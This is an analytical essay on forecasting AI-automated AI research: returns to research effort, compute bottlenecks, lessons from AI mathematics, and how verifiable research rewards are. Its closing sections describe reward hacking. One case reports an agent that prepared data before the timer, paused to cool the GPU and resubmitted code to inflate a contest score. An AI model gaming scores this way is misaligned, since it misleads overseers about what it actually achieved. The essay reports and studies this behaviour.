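| Multiply by 1.45 | The vision data leave out post-training | 4 |
| Reduce by a quarter | Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
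| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers have no new scales of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Returns fall as software improves before full automation | 1.2 |

The simulation draws r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with equal probability for equal ratios. The chance that r is above 1 is therefore ln 3.6 / ln 9, or 58%. Their statement that progress will probably (about 60%) accelerate after the initial speed-up comes from this calculation. The percentage depends entirely on the centre and width they chose for the range.

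The median r depends heavily on the doubling for capability. Davidson and Houlden base the doubling on small machine learning experiments, which suggested a factor of about 1.7, and on studies of human productivity, which suggested about 2.5. Without it, the median r would be 0.6, and a range of the same width would give only about a 27% chance of acceleration. A forecaster who thinks the doubling is too generous should therefore expect progress to slow after the initial jump.

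In the simulation, r also falls steadily as software approaches a limit, set 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. At the median, r drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of that distance on a log scale. The simulation gives a 57% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and an 18% chance of at least ten.

Most of the first probability seems to come from the initial jump. Since software accounts for half of past progress in the model, three years of overall progress means six years of software progress. The chance of drawing an initial speed-up above 6 is 60%, so if the initial pace held steady for a year, the probability would be almost the same. The chance of ten years of progress depends more on r. It rises to 32% in a variant where AI takes over the research gradually, the median r is higher (1.7), and the limit is more distant.

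### Problems with measuring effort

Nobody knows which measure of effort is right. For chess, Erdil and colleagues suggest one could count either the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from a smaller base, so using it gives a lower r.

Suppose AI efficiency triples each year. If the staff of the leading companies also triples, r is 1. But those companies also use ideas from universities and other parts of machine learning. If that broader group grows 1.5-fold a year (an invented figure), r is 2.7. The broader count includes many people whose work contributes nothing to language models, so it isn't clearly better than counting only the companies' staff.

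Measuring spending avoids some of these choices, but a company that doubles its research budget may get less than twice as much research if it has to offer higher salaries. Erdil and colleagues propose that any measure of effort should at least predict progress significantly better than the assumption that effort has no effect. They often found no measure that did.

These problems add to the uncertainty in the table of estimates, where the intervals already include values above and below 1. The vision interval of 0.8 to 2.4 assumes that the number of authors is the right measure of research effort. More data of the same kind would narrow the interval but would not test that assumption.

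Davidson and Houlden also extrapolate the model far beyond the data. They multiply research labour by 900 at once, while Jones designed the model for economies whose research effort grows by a few percent a year. The equation allows an enormous workforce to make years of progress in an afternoon, even though some experiments must finish before researchers can design the next ones.

AI labour may also run into diminishing returns sooner than human labour. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR study of agents that tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1% improvement. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The curve comes from a single run, so it's weak evidence about research in general. Still, if extra AI labour often has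 so little effect, estimates of r based on human effort will be too high.

### Experiment compute as a bottleneck

The r of 1.4 for vision is calculated as if researchers produced all of the progress, including any part that came from running more experiments. Suppose research effort depends equally on labour and experiment compute, and both grew at the same rate in the past. If AI then multiplies the labour while compute stays fixed, r halves to 0.7. Vision would move from the last row of the table of doubling times to the first.

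Davidson and Houlden reduced r by only a quarter for this reason. They argue that the most important experiments are about as large as a company's best model. Those models grew along with the supply of compute, so companies could not run more of these experiments in the past either, yet progress continued.

How much this matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for explosive growth in three situations:

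- If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough that r only has to exceed 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight of labour has to exceed 1. With equal weights, r has to exceed 2.
- If σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort. Growth can then be explosive only if ideas get easier to find as efficiency improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

Their two estimates of σ, 2.58 and roughly zero, therefore support opposite conclusions, although both reflect the same change in company budgets. From 2014 to 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the four companies in the data spent a growing share of their money on it, which suggests that they were replacing staff with compute. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment at that scale rose faster than wages. By this measure, the companies spent a growing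 share on experiments that were becoming more expensive relative to staff, which suggests that their staff could not do without them.

The disagreement is largely about whether researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company with a fixed number of chips can run more and more experiments at a given scale, such as GPT-3's. They also note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Whitfill and Wu reply to the first kind of argument that better algorithms also make the frontier model more capable, so the number of experiments at frontier scale stays the same.

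Small experiments don't automatically remove the bottleneck either. If researchers can always extrapolate from a run a thousand times smaller, they can do a thousand times as many useful experiments, but this is a one-off gain. To remove the bottleneck, they would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. Eth and Davidson think AI could also get more from each experiment by catching bugs beforehand, choosing more informative tests and stopping a run once its result is clear. These gains seem likely, but it's hard to say how long they could continue.

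A σ below 1 doesn't necessarily stop an acceleration early. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a σ of about 0.83 and calculates that even unlimited superintelligent labour could speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That is a firm ceiling, but a very high one. With equal weights for labour and compute, the ceiling is

$$2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

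The ceiling is 2 when σ is 0.5, 32 when σ is 0.83 and 512 when σ is 0.9. Since the available data cannot distinguish between a σ of 0 and a σ of 2.6, they provide almost no evidence about where the ceiling is. A forecaster should probably treat compute as a reason to lower r and allow for an eventual ceiling, without assuming it is close.

Training new models also takes time. Davidson and Houlden simulated a company that uses part of each software improvement to shorten its training runs, and their results hardly changed.

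### A threshold that companies could measure

Most of these forecasts begin with full automation. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI's partial contribution to research is already enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They express the condition in terms of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

$$r \times \varepsilon_{E,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here ε_{E,C} is the proportional increase in research effort when AI improves by one ECI point, and ε_{C,A} is the number of ECI points a company gains when the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by 1.

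Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because they take both efficiency and research effort to have tripled each year. The efficiency figure is the usual estimate for pretraining. They calculate growth in effort by averaging the growth in staff and in experiment compute, weighted by spending. Both grew about threefold, so the weights make little difference. Compute used to run AI systems as researchers should also count, but companies don't publish how much they spend on it, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that its share was still small.

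They set ε_{C,A} at 6.5, based on how ECI scores rise with training compute. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds roughly 6.5 points, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect, which need not hold if the algorithms work best at large scale. The threshold is then:

$$\varepsilon_{E,C} > \frac{1}{1 \times 6.5} \approx 0.15$$

Gaining one ECI point thus takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. Further ideas are then harder to find, and with r at 1, maintaining the same pace takes about 15% more research effort. If the better model increases research effort by more than that, the next point will come sooner, even with no new staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues use the example of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research at least 15% more productive.

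The estimate of the actual gain comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's technical staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. Spread over 16 points, that is ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. The left side of the condition is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

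However, the threshold depends on r, which depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. Keeping the other inputs the same gives:

| Annual algorithmic progress | r | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 0.43 | 36% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.6-fold | 1.2 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The 9% estimate is above the threshold for Epoch AI's best guess of 10-fold progress, but it is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The gain also applies only to labour, so if labour accounts for half of research effort, effort only doubles. That is about 4% per point, which is below every threshold in the table. The comparison also uses two different models, because the staff reported their fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

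An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. As a made-up example, if effort doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have added about 17%, above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

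Updating the calculation will require new figures for both effort and productivity. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If this has made total research effort grow much faster than threefold a year, dividing the old rate of progress by the new growth in effort would make r too low. Both rates need to come from the same period, and the extra effort may take time to affect progress.

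A company below the threshold can still accelerate, because the threshold assumes a fixed stock of chips. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips to help train the next models. A forecast for a company that keeps buying chips therefore has to include both this financial feedback and the effect of AI on research.

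## Using AI's progress in mathematics as a guide to AI research

Mathematics is the first research field in which AI went from weak to leading within a few years. It resembles AI research more closely than Go does, because AI is solving problems that people had failed to solve, and the systems doing so are mostly general-purpose language models like those that now write code and run experiments at AI companies. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) treats mathematics as a preview of what will happen to AI research. This is a large part of why he now expects superintelligence much sooner than he did early in the year.

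### From arithmetic to open problems

Patel recounts that language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition in 2024. Specialised programs were further ahead. In summer 2024 Google DeepMind released AlphaProof, which solved problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. In *Mathematics in the Age of Machines*, Wang thought that perhaps the only surprise was how soon it appeared. Students train for olympiads by practising on similar problems, and a task that rewards practice should suit machine learning.

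In July 2025, a general-purpose model from OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Contestants get six problems over two days and must write a proof for each, which can run to several pages. According to Scientific American, AI systems had failed badly at such problems until that year.

Within months, AI was also helping to resolve open problems. In January 2026 Storyboard18 reported that several of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems had recently been reclassified from open to solved with some credit to AI, although in some cases a model had only helped to find relevant earlier work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how the company ran an internal model in February on all ten problems of First Proof, a research-level challenge written by experts. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five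 of the attempts were probably correct, but that another that had seemed likely to be correct was wrong.

In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that a smooth fluid flow can break down in finite time under the standard equations of fluid motion. That question had been open for roughly 90 years and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 papers with solutions or progress on 372 more problems.

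Some of these results took far more effort than others. In *Noam Brown* (2026), an interview with an OpenAI researcher, Patel describes the Navier–Stokes system as 10,000 AI agents that used 130 billion tokens (fragments of text) over 88 hours. He equates this to 4,000 years of one person's full-time thinking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates that the average October result took 1 to 20 million tokens. By these figures, Navier–Stokes took at least 6,500 times as many.

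This sequence of milestones gives dates but not a rate of progress, because each milestone is a different test. Forecasters therefore have no common scale for comparing the improvement from 2023 to 2024 with that from 2025 to 2026.

### What a success rate needs

In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents solutions to ten problems that had each seen no progress on their main question for at least a decade. OpenAI put the cost of each solution at under $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If it tried 1,000 problems at that price and solved only these ten, each solution cost $200,000.

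In October the company supplied the missing number. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports. The success rate still depends on what counts as a success. Applying the percentages from Leech and colleagues to the 372 problems gives:

| What counts as success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
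|---|---|---|
| A solution or some progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution (63%) | About 234 | 5.9% |
| A complete proof in Lean (42%) | About 156 | 3.9% |

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Errors can surface later in results that don't yet have a Lean proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that paper. Leech and colleagues count 14 more that needed repairs within four days, which they consider normal for research mathematics. Three of 722 is a small share, but one mistake led to all three withdrawals, so the papers are not independent. The October solution to Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers (can any algorithm tell whether an equation has a solution in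 fractions?) likewise depends on two other papers from the same day.

The effort put into each attempt also matters. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. But one of the most important results, the first proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a whole band of the region where they might lie, did not come from the standard procedure. These zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. Leech and colleagues suspect that the proof took far more than three hours. Some of the 3,600 or so failures might also become successes with the kind of effort that OpenAI put into Navier–Stokes.

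Finally, the success rate depends on which problems are chosen. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. A different choice of problems is a more likely explanation for the fall to 9% than a worse model. They also find that the October results include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank as most important. That is 18%, about twice the overall rate, though an AI ranking may favour the kinds of problems that AI can solve.

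Measuring the pace of progress requires results from successive models on the same problems with the same budget. First Proof had a fixed list of problems, but ten are too few. Five successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 81%, so only a very large improvement would be detectable.

### Patel's argument

Patel starts from the observation that AI has already solved problems that someone else had stated precisely. He grants that AI has progressed most where answers are easiest to verify, such as in finding counterexamples, and that it has not come up with new theories in the same way. He may concede too much about counterexamples, since Leech and colleagues classify only 78 of the 372 October results (21%) as counterexamples, and most of the rest are general proofs.

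He then argues that this narrow ability is more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so the idea of group theory matters far more to them than the exact number of unit distances among n dots, which interests them mainly because it might lead to new theory. AI companies want a recipe that trains better models, and Patel thinks deep learning has needed little new theory in the last 15 years. Working through thousands of random conjectures is a poor way to do mathematics, but the equivalent in machine learning would be extremely valuable.

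This seems right about what companies want, but they may not be able to get it without understanding. A researcher who sees a gain in a small model still has to judge whether it will also appear in a large one.

Finally, Patel argues that many advances in AI combine known ideas from neighbouring areas, and that AI's successes in mathematics came from doing the same thing with great persistence. The zeta function result fits this description fairly well. Its proof introduces a new sieve (a technique for counting primes), but the paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

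Patel's example from AI research is the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. He draws on an argument by Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, that people could have invented it two years earlier. Many had already identified attention, a mechanism that lets a network draw directly on distant parts of a text, as a way to carry information across long passages and do more of the training in parallel. The Transformer kept attention and dropped the word-by-word processing of LSTMs. It also shows that work on a narrow problem can produce a general advance. Patel notes in his reply to critics that its inventors were trying to improve translation, and the same design turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images.

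The Transformer was also cheap to test. Its advantage over LSTMs shows up even in tiny experiments, and the 2017 team trained its basic version in 12 hours on eight GPUs, which costs about $200 at $2 per GPU-hour. Suppose researchers in 2015 had 100 promising ideas to combine. Testing every pair at $200 each would have cost about $1 million, and testing every set of three about $32 million, which a large AI company could easily afford today. An AI system with no special insight might have found the right combination by testing them all.

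However, this calculation benefits from hindsight, because it assumes that the right ingredients were on the list. Two of the Transformer's components, residual connections and layer normalisation, came out only in December 2015 and July 2016, so someone working in mid-2015 would have had to invent them or find substitutes. Each combination can also be built in many ways, most of which fail for uninteresting reasons. The total also depends heavily on the price of a trial. At $50,000 per trial instead of $200, testing every set of three would cost $8 billion.

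### Who asks the questions

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, objects that solving stated problems is only part of mathematics. Machines took over numerical calculation, which once filled about half of eminent mathematicians' working lives, then symbolic work such as solving integrals, and proof is next. Ord considers asking the right questions and opening new fields more important, and in August 2026 he saw very little evidence that AI could do either.

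Good mathematical questions are hard to find because there are so many bad ones. A journal line of 60 characters, drawn from 50 symbols, can be filled in about 10¹⁰² ways. A machine that checked a million of these strings per second would get through only about 3 × 10²⁷ in 100 trillion years. Mathematicians must therefore have some way to reach the important questions without generating the rest. Ord knows of no good benchmark for this skill, so AI companies also lack a good reward for training it.

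He adds that a yes-or-no question already contains all but one bit of the information in the theorem that answers it. That is true, but bits measure the length of a statement, not how hard it is to settle. The Navier–Stokes question took 90 years to answer, even though only one bit was missing.

New fields are rarer still. Ord thinks Euclid could have grasped the basic ideas of curved, fractal and higher-dimensional geometry in an afternoon, yet people took two thousand years to think of them. Within an existing field, he expects proofs to bring diminishing returns after a few decades, until someone opens a new field. If AI research works the same way, automated researchers might quickly exhaust the improvements available to current methods and then slow down for lack of a new approach.

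Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions. For a good deal of AI research this is a strong answer, because a company can hand its AI systems a question that everyone agrees on, such as how to predict text better with the same compute. But researchers also have to decide which of many possible experiments to run, and Ord compares asking good questions in mathematics to finding hypotheses worth testing in science. The October results do not bear on this skill, since OpenAI gave the model its 4,000 problems. (Ord does not claim that AI will never acquire it, and he thinks it may do so very quickly.)

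### When solved problems do not add up to progress

In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) supposes that AI has the abilities Ord doubts and describes how progress might still stall. He stresses that this scenario is not a prediction. He was speaking at an OpenAI summit whose participants assumed that AI would become robustly superhuman at mathematics.

It starts from trends he already sees in 2026. The number of new papers is rising steeply, and many groups are solving the same problems. Three groups produced very similar proofs of Feige's 1/e conjecture, a statement in probability theory, almost simultaneously, and two of the groups disclosed that AI had found their proofs. Anthropic replicated many of OpenAI's recent results.

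By 2027 in Litt's scenario, universities still reward papers and solved conjectures, so mathematicians ask a model to pick a conjecture, resolve it and check the work. Hardly anyone reads the output. Mathematicians also stop discussing unfinished work, because a model can reconstruct a paper from a few key ideas. Several colleagues have told Litt that they already keep quiet for this reason. In 2028 translating proofs into Lean becomes easy, which exposes and repairs many errors in the literature. But the formal version sometimes differs from the English one in ways that readers miss, so they can trust the statements more than the ideas. From 2029 models also build theories and pose conjectures, and it is unclear who engages with this work.

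Much of this depends on people wanting to understand mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in the October papers once they understood them, unless people are happy to leave the understanding and applying to AI as well. An AI company might be happy to do so, because it benefits from a new training method that works even if none of its staff read the explanation.

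Duplication is a more serious problem for AI research. Companies keep their methods secret, so several may pay to make the same discovery, and thousands of copies of one model may have much the same ideas. In the Jones model, this is a reason to choose a low value for λ, the exponent on research effort. A hundredfold increase in effort would speed up progress 16-fold with λ at 0.6, but only fourfold with λ at 0.3. Litt's examples suggest that the number of AI researchers may be a poor measure of useful effort, though they do not settle the value of λ.

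### The cost of checking an idea

Checking a proof doesn't require training a model, but testing a proposed improvement to a language model usually takes at least one training run. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the compute for the average October result cost $100 to $1,000. Patel says that he and Jerry Han used tens of thousands of dollars of GPU time, perhaps as much as $100,000, to study why pretraining has improved, even though their models were small.

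This difference changes what cheaper AI can do. Suppose a model uses $500 of compute to develop each idea, and that an idea in AI research then needs a $50,000 experiment. If running the model becomes ten times cheaper, the same budget covers ten times as many ideas in mathematics. In AI research, the number of ideas it covers grows by a factor of only

$$\frac{500 + 50{,}000}{50 + 50{,}000} \approx 1.009$$

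which is less than 1% more. A better model could still help a great deal by proposing better ideas, but trying thousands and keeping the few that work becomes expensive. At October's success rate of 9.3%, each success would cost about $5,400 in mathematics and $540,000 in AI research.

The $50,000 figure is only an illustration, and some AI research costs far less to check, as the first Transformer did. Mathematics is a reasonable guide to such research. It is a worse guide to changes that help only in large models, because a cheap test of those changes can give the wrong answer, whereas a correct proof remains correct when used in a bigger theorem.

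### Which forecasts the record supports

As a reference class, mathematics has the unusual strength that its record includes research problems the best people had failed to solve. Its main weakness is selection bias, because mathematics attracts attention partly for how fast AI has progressed there. In an interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, Patel said he was interested in the subject because AI had progressed faster there than in any other field. The same models remain poor at other work. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

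One model also produced all of the October results. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have reported advances too, so the progress probably doesn't depend on a method known only to OpenAI. But these companies train their models in similar ways, so mathematics is still a single case for most purposes.

AI's record in mathematics is most useful for forecasting when AI will match experts at well-scoped research tasks. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture came 10 months after olympiad gold, and the Navier–Stokes proof came 14 months after it. A forecaster might therefore start by assuming a gap of about a year between AI matching the best students at some kind of task and AI solving problems that had defeated the experts. To apply this to AI research, the forecaster has to choose a test of machine learning skill equivalent to the olympiad, and there is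 no obvious candidate. Experiments in AI research are also expensive, which is a reason to expect a longer gap.

Mathematics is a poor guide to how fast AI research will move after that. Nobody has measured how much faster mathematics as a whole now advances, and counting solved problems does not measure this if Ord and Litt are right about what else progress requires. Mathematics also lacks a feedback loop, because proving one theorem does little to make a model better at proving the next. Models got better at mathematics because AI companies improved their training methods and bought more chips, whereas an AI that succeeded at AI research would directly improve its successors. The dates from 2023 to 2026 are therefore equally compatible with returns to research (r) of 0.7, at which fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips would slow down, and 1.4, at which it would accelerate.

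## Checking whether research success can be verified and rewarded

A Go program learns from the result of each game, and a model that does mathematics can learn from whether a proof checker accepts its proofs. If AI research can be scored as reliably, companies can train models to be better researchers by letting them practise. If only part of the work can be scored this way, AI may become far better than people at that part while the rest stays almost as slow as before. Forecasts that borrow a rate of progress from games or mathematics therefore need to estimate how much of AI research can be scored reliably.

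### What a usable reward needs

The result of a Go game is close to an ideal reward. A game takes only seconds of GPU time, and the result arrives soon enough to affect what the program tries next. The result directly measures the goal, which is to win. It is also hard to exploit, because the program cannot change the rules of play or scoring.

The compute each experiment needs limits how many an agent can run. With 3,000 GPU-hours, an agent can test 6,000 ideas that each need half an hour on one GPU, but only three that each need 1,000 GPU-hours. When each experiment depends on the result of the one before, the time each takes is also a limit, even with unlimited chips. An agent can run 336 half-hour experiments in a week, but only 12 month-long experiments in a year.

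Faithfulness is harder to check. A measure often tracks a goal until someone optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, users tend to approve of helpful answers, but a model trained to win approval may learn to flatter them.

An agent can also raise a score in a way that its designer did not intend, which is called reward hacking or specification gaming. For example, an agent asked to speed up a program might move the slow steps outside the part that the timer covers. Agents can exploit random variation too, because two training runs with identical settings end with slightly different scores. If an agent runs a useless method ten times and reports only the best result, that result will on average be 1.5 standard deviations too high. With 150 runs, it will be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. An honest agent that tries 150 useless methods and keeps the best one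 will overstate its result by the same amount.

### From GPU kernels to research directions

A GPU kernel is a small program that does one of the calculations in a neural network. An agent can rewrite a kernel, confirm that it still gives the right answers and time it, all without training a model. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, an AI system sped up a kernel used in AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, making it over 15% faster than the best human version.

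Compression can be scored even more securely. Vals AI's *RSI Index* gives an agent a fixed collection of data and 24 hours of experiments on one GPU. The agent's program must restore the data byte for byte, and its size counts towards the total, so the agent gains nothing by hiding data in it. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 1.2505 bits per byte, within 1% of the reference program's 1.2435, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, reached 1.3560. However, the agent can see the data while it works, so the score measures how well a method compresses that collection, not whether it would help elsewhere.

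Training a small language model faster is closer to what AI companies do. The researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on nanochat, a small training program, for about two days. The agent tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20 that Karpathy had not found by hand. Together, these cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%.

Such changes are less certain to help a large model. A company can measure a large model's held-out loss (its error in predicting text that it did not train on) as exactly as a small model's, but it has to train the large model first. Testing a method on a small model instead takes less compute, but the result can overstate or understate the method's benefit to a large model when that benefit depends on scale.

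Companies also want models to be useful, and they often measure this with benchmarks. The 2025 Interconnects essay *State of play of AI progress* describes companies paying thousands to millions of dollars for training data that looks nearly identical to popular benchmarks. Training on this data can raise a model's score much more than its usefulness.

Researchers have to make other decisions before any score is available. Held-out loss could show that GPT-3 predicted text better than a smaller model, but only after OpenAI had decided that such a large model was worth training. Questions that nobody has posed yet are even harder to score, because nobody can design a test without knowing the question.

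| Research task | Cheap and fast? | Faithful to the goal? | Hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a GPU kernel | Yes | Yes, if the answers stay correct | Mostly, if the agent cannot alter the timing |
| Compressing fixed data | Yes | Only for that data | Yes |
| Training a small model faster | Yes | Partly: the change may not help large models | Only with repeated runs and secure timing |
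| Lowering a large model's held-out loss | No | Partly: predicting text is not the same as being useful | Mostly, if the test text stays hidden |
| Fixing a measurable fault, such as flattery | Yes, in small models | As far as the benchmarks are | Only with several benchmarks, some of them hidden |
| Answering an open research question | No: experts may need days to judge the answer | Depends on the judges | No: a developer can submit many papers and report the successes |
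| Choosing a research direction | No: results may take months or years | No agreed measure | No agreed measure |

### The dispute over proxies

In his November 2026 reply to critics, Patel argues that AI research has many verifiable proxies, chiefly held-out loss, which is the basis of pretraining. He also proposes tests that would suit any kind of AI: how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematics problems it solves, and how soon a system that has read nothing written after 1700 works out general relativity. He adds that a real improvement in learning should show up on many tests, because learning methods are general. Developers first got reasoning models to work on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the same approach then proved useful in many other areas.

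Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel was answering, objects that he skips the hard part, defining the metric. She says most of the work of building human-level AI is “converting fuzzy concepts to formalized objects you can climb without gaming”. That conversion takes data and training environments that capture the concept, and mistakes in them are expensive to fix later.

Patel's examples vary in how practical they are. Held-out loss can be measured exactly and with little compute for small models. The general relativity test would be much harder to use, because developers would have to train a model on the limited text that survives from before 1700, keep out any later ideas, and decide how many hints to allow. They would then learn whether one model had succeeded, but not which of a hundred changes to its training was responsible. The video game test is more practical, but a model could do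 well by practising on thousands of similar games, and its score would then measure that practice as much as its ability to learn something new.

His argument from generality is more convincing, since a trick that raises one score is unlikely to raise twenty unrelated ones. But someone still has to choose the twenty scores and check that they measure the right things.

In a related objection, Interconnects argued in 2025 that AI systems have surpassed people by the widest margins where, as with AlphaGo, the training environment included everything the system had to deal with. AI research is not closed in this way. Success is easy to verify in some parts of it, such as lowering the loss or processing more text, but Interconnects argued that those parts were not limiting progress.

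A commenter who considers a rapid intelligence explosion likely replied that *AI 2027*, the forecast that Interconnects was criticising, assumes that AI will eventually beat people even at messy research, not that all research is easy to check. According to the commenter, the forecast allows about five years of work, without AI speeding it up, to get from AI that can replace only research engineers to AI that is better than people at messy research. On that view, the important question is whether AI can learn research skills that nobody can score, perhaps by generalising from skills that people can score, as reasoning models did to some extent.

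### What agents achieve when people supply the score

Experiments published in 2026 bear on both sides of this dispute. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine Claude agents to find a way to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The problem resembles that of people supervising AI more capable than themselves. The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovered:

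$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model's score} - \text{weak model's score}}{\text{strong model's score with correct labels} - \text{weak model's score}}$$

Suppose the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% if it trained on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 79.4% recovers 0.97 of the gap. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

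However, when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas at a larger scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it added 0.5 points, which is within random variation. They suspect that they applied it badly, but they also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular data and models. They concluded that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting. Their conclusion is close to Cindy Wu's position, although they are enthusiastic about automation.

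A later project, described in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), put much of its effort into the evaluation. The researchers gave agents ten measurable faults to correct in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false beliefs) and privacy violations. For up to 48 hours per fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score.

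Each fault had three to five benchmarks, whose test questions the agents never saw. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed, and the method's score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. A monitor read the agents' code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities did not count. One further benchmark, which the agents did not know about, tested whether the improvement was real.

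On that hidden benchmark, the top method beat the untreated model for all ten faults. The researchers also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults, from 28 people with AI safety experience, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

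This comparison favours the agents because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore present it as evidence for a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

When the agents optimised a single benchmark, their improvements did not generalise. This supports Patel's argument that it is hard to satisfy several metrics at once by accident. But people chose and validated those metrics, so the experiment does not show that agents could have done this work, which Cindy Wu considers the hardest part.

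### Real improvements and gamed ones

An agent may game a score that works well for people. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small labelled pictures, and programmers compete to train a network on it to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible. The record on one GPU was 1.98 seconds when Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 tried to beat it. Each model had five attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Fable 5 improved on the record by 22% according to the test's timing, but an audit and 200 repeat runs confirmed an improvement of only 7.6%.

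The real improvement came from training on shrunken pictures first and moving to full size later, so that the early steps need less computation. Programmers already did this with larger pictures, but it was new to this contest, and Fable arrived at it in four of its five attempts. The idea also came up in Opus's and GPT-5.5's attempts, but neither model tested it, and neither improved on the record.

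Fable also did the slow data preparation before the timer started. It paused for 60 seconds to let the GPU cool down and run slightly faster, and it resubmitted the same code to try to get a faster machine. It turned to many of these tricks only after it had finished what it treated as the real work and received an automatic message to keep going. Its notes used the word "genuine" only for the real improvements, so it could evidently distinguish them from the tricks. A company that uses such agents has to use some of the time they save to audit their results.

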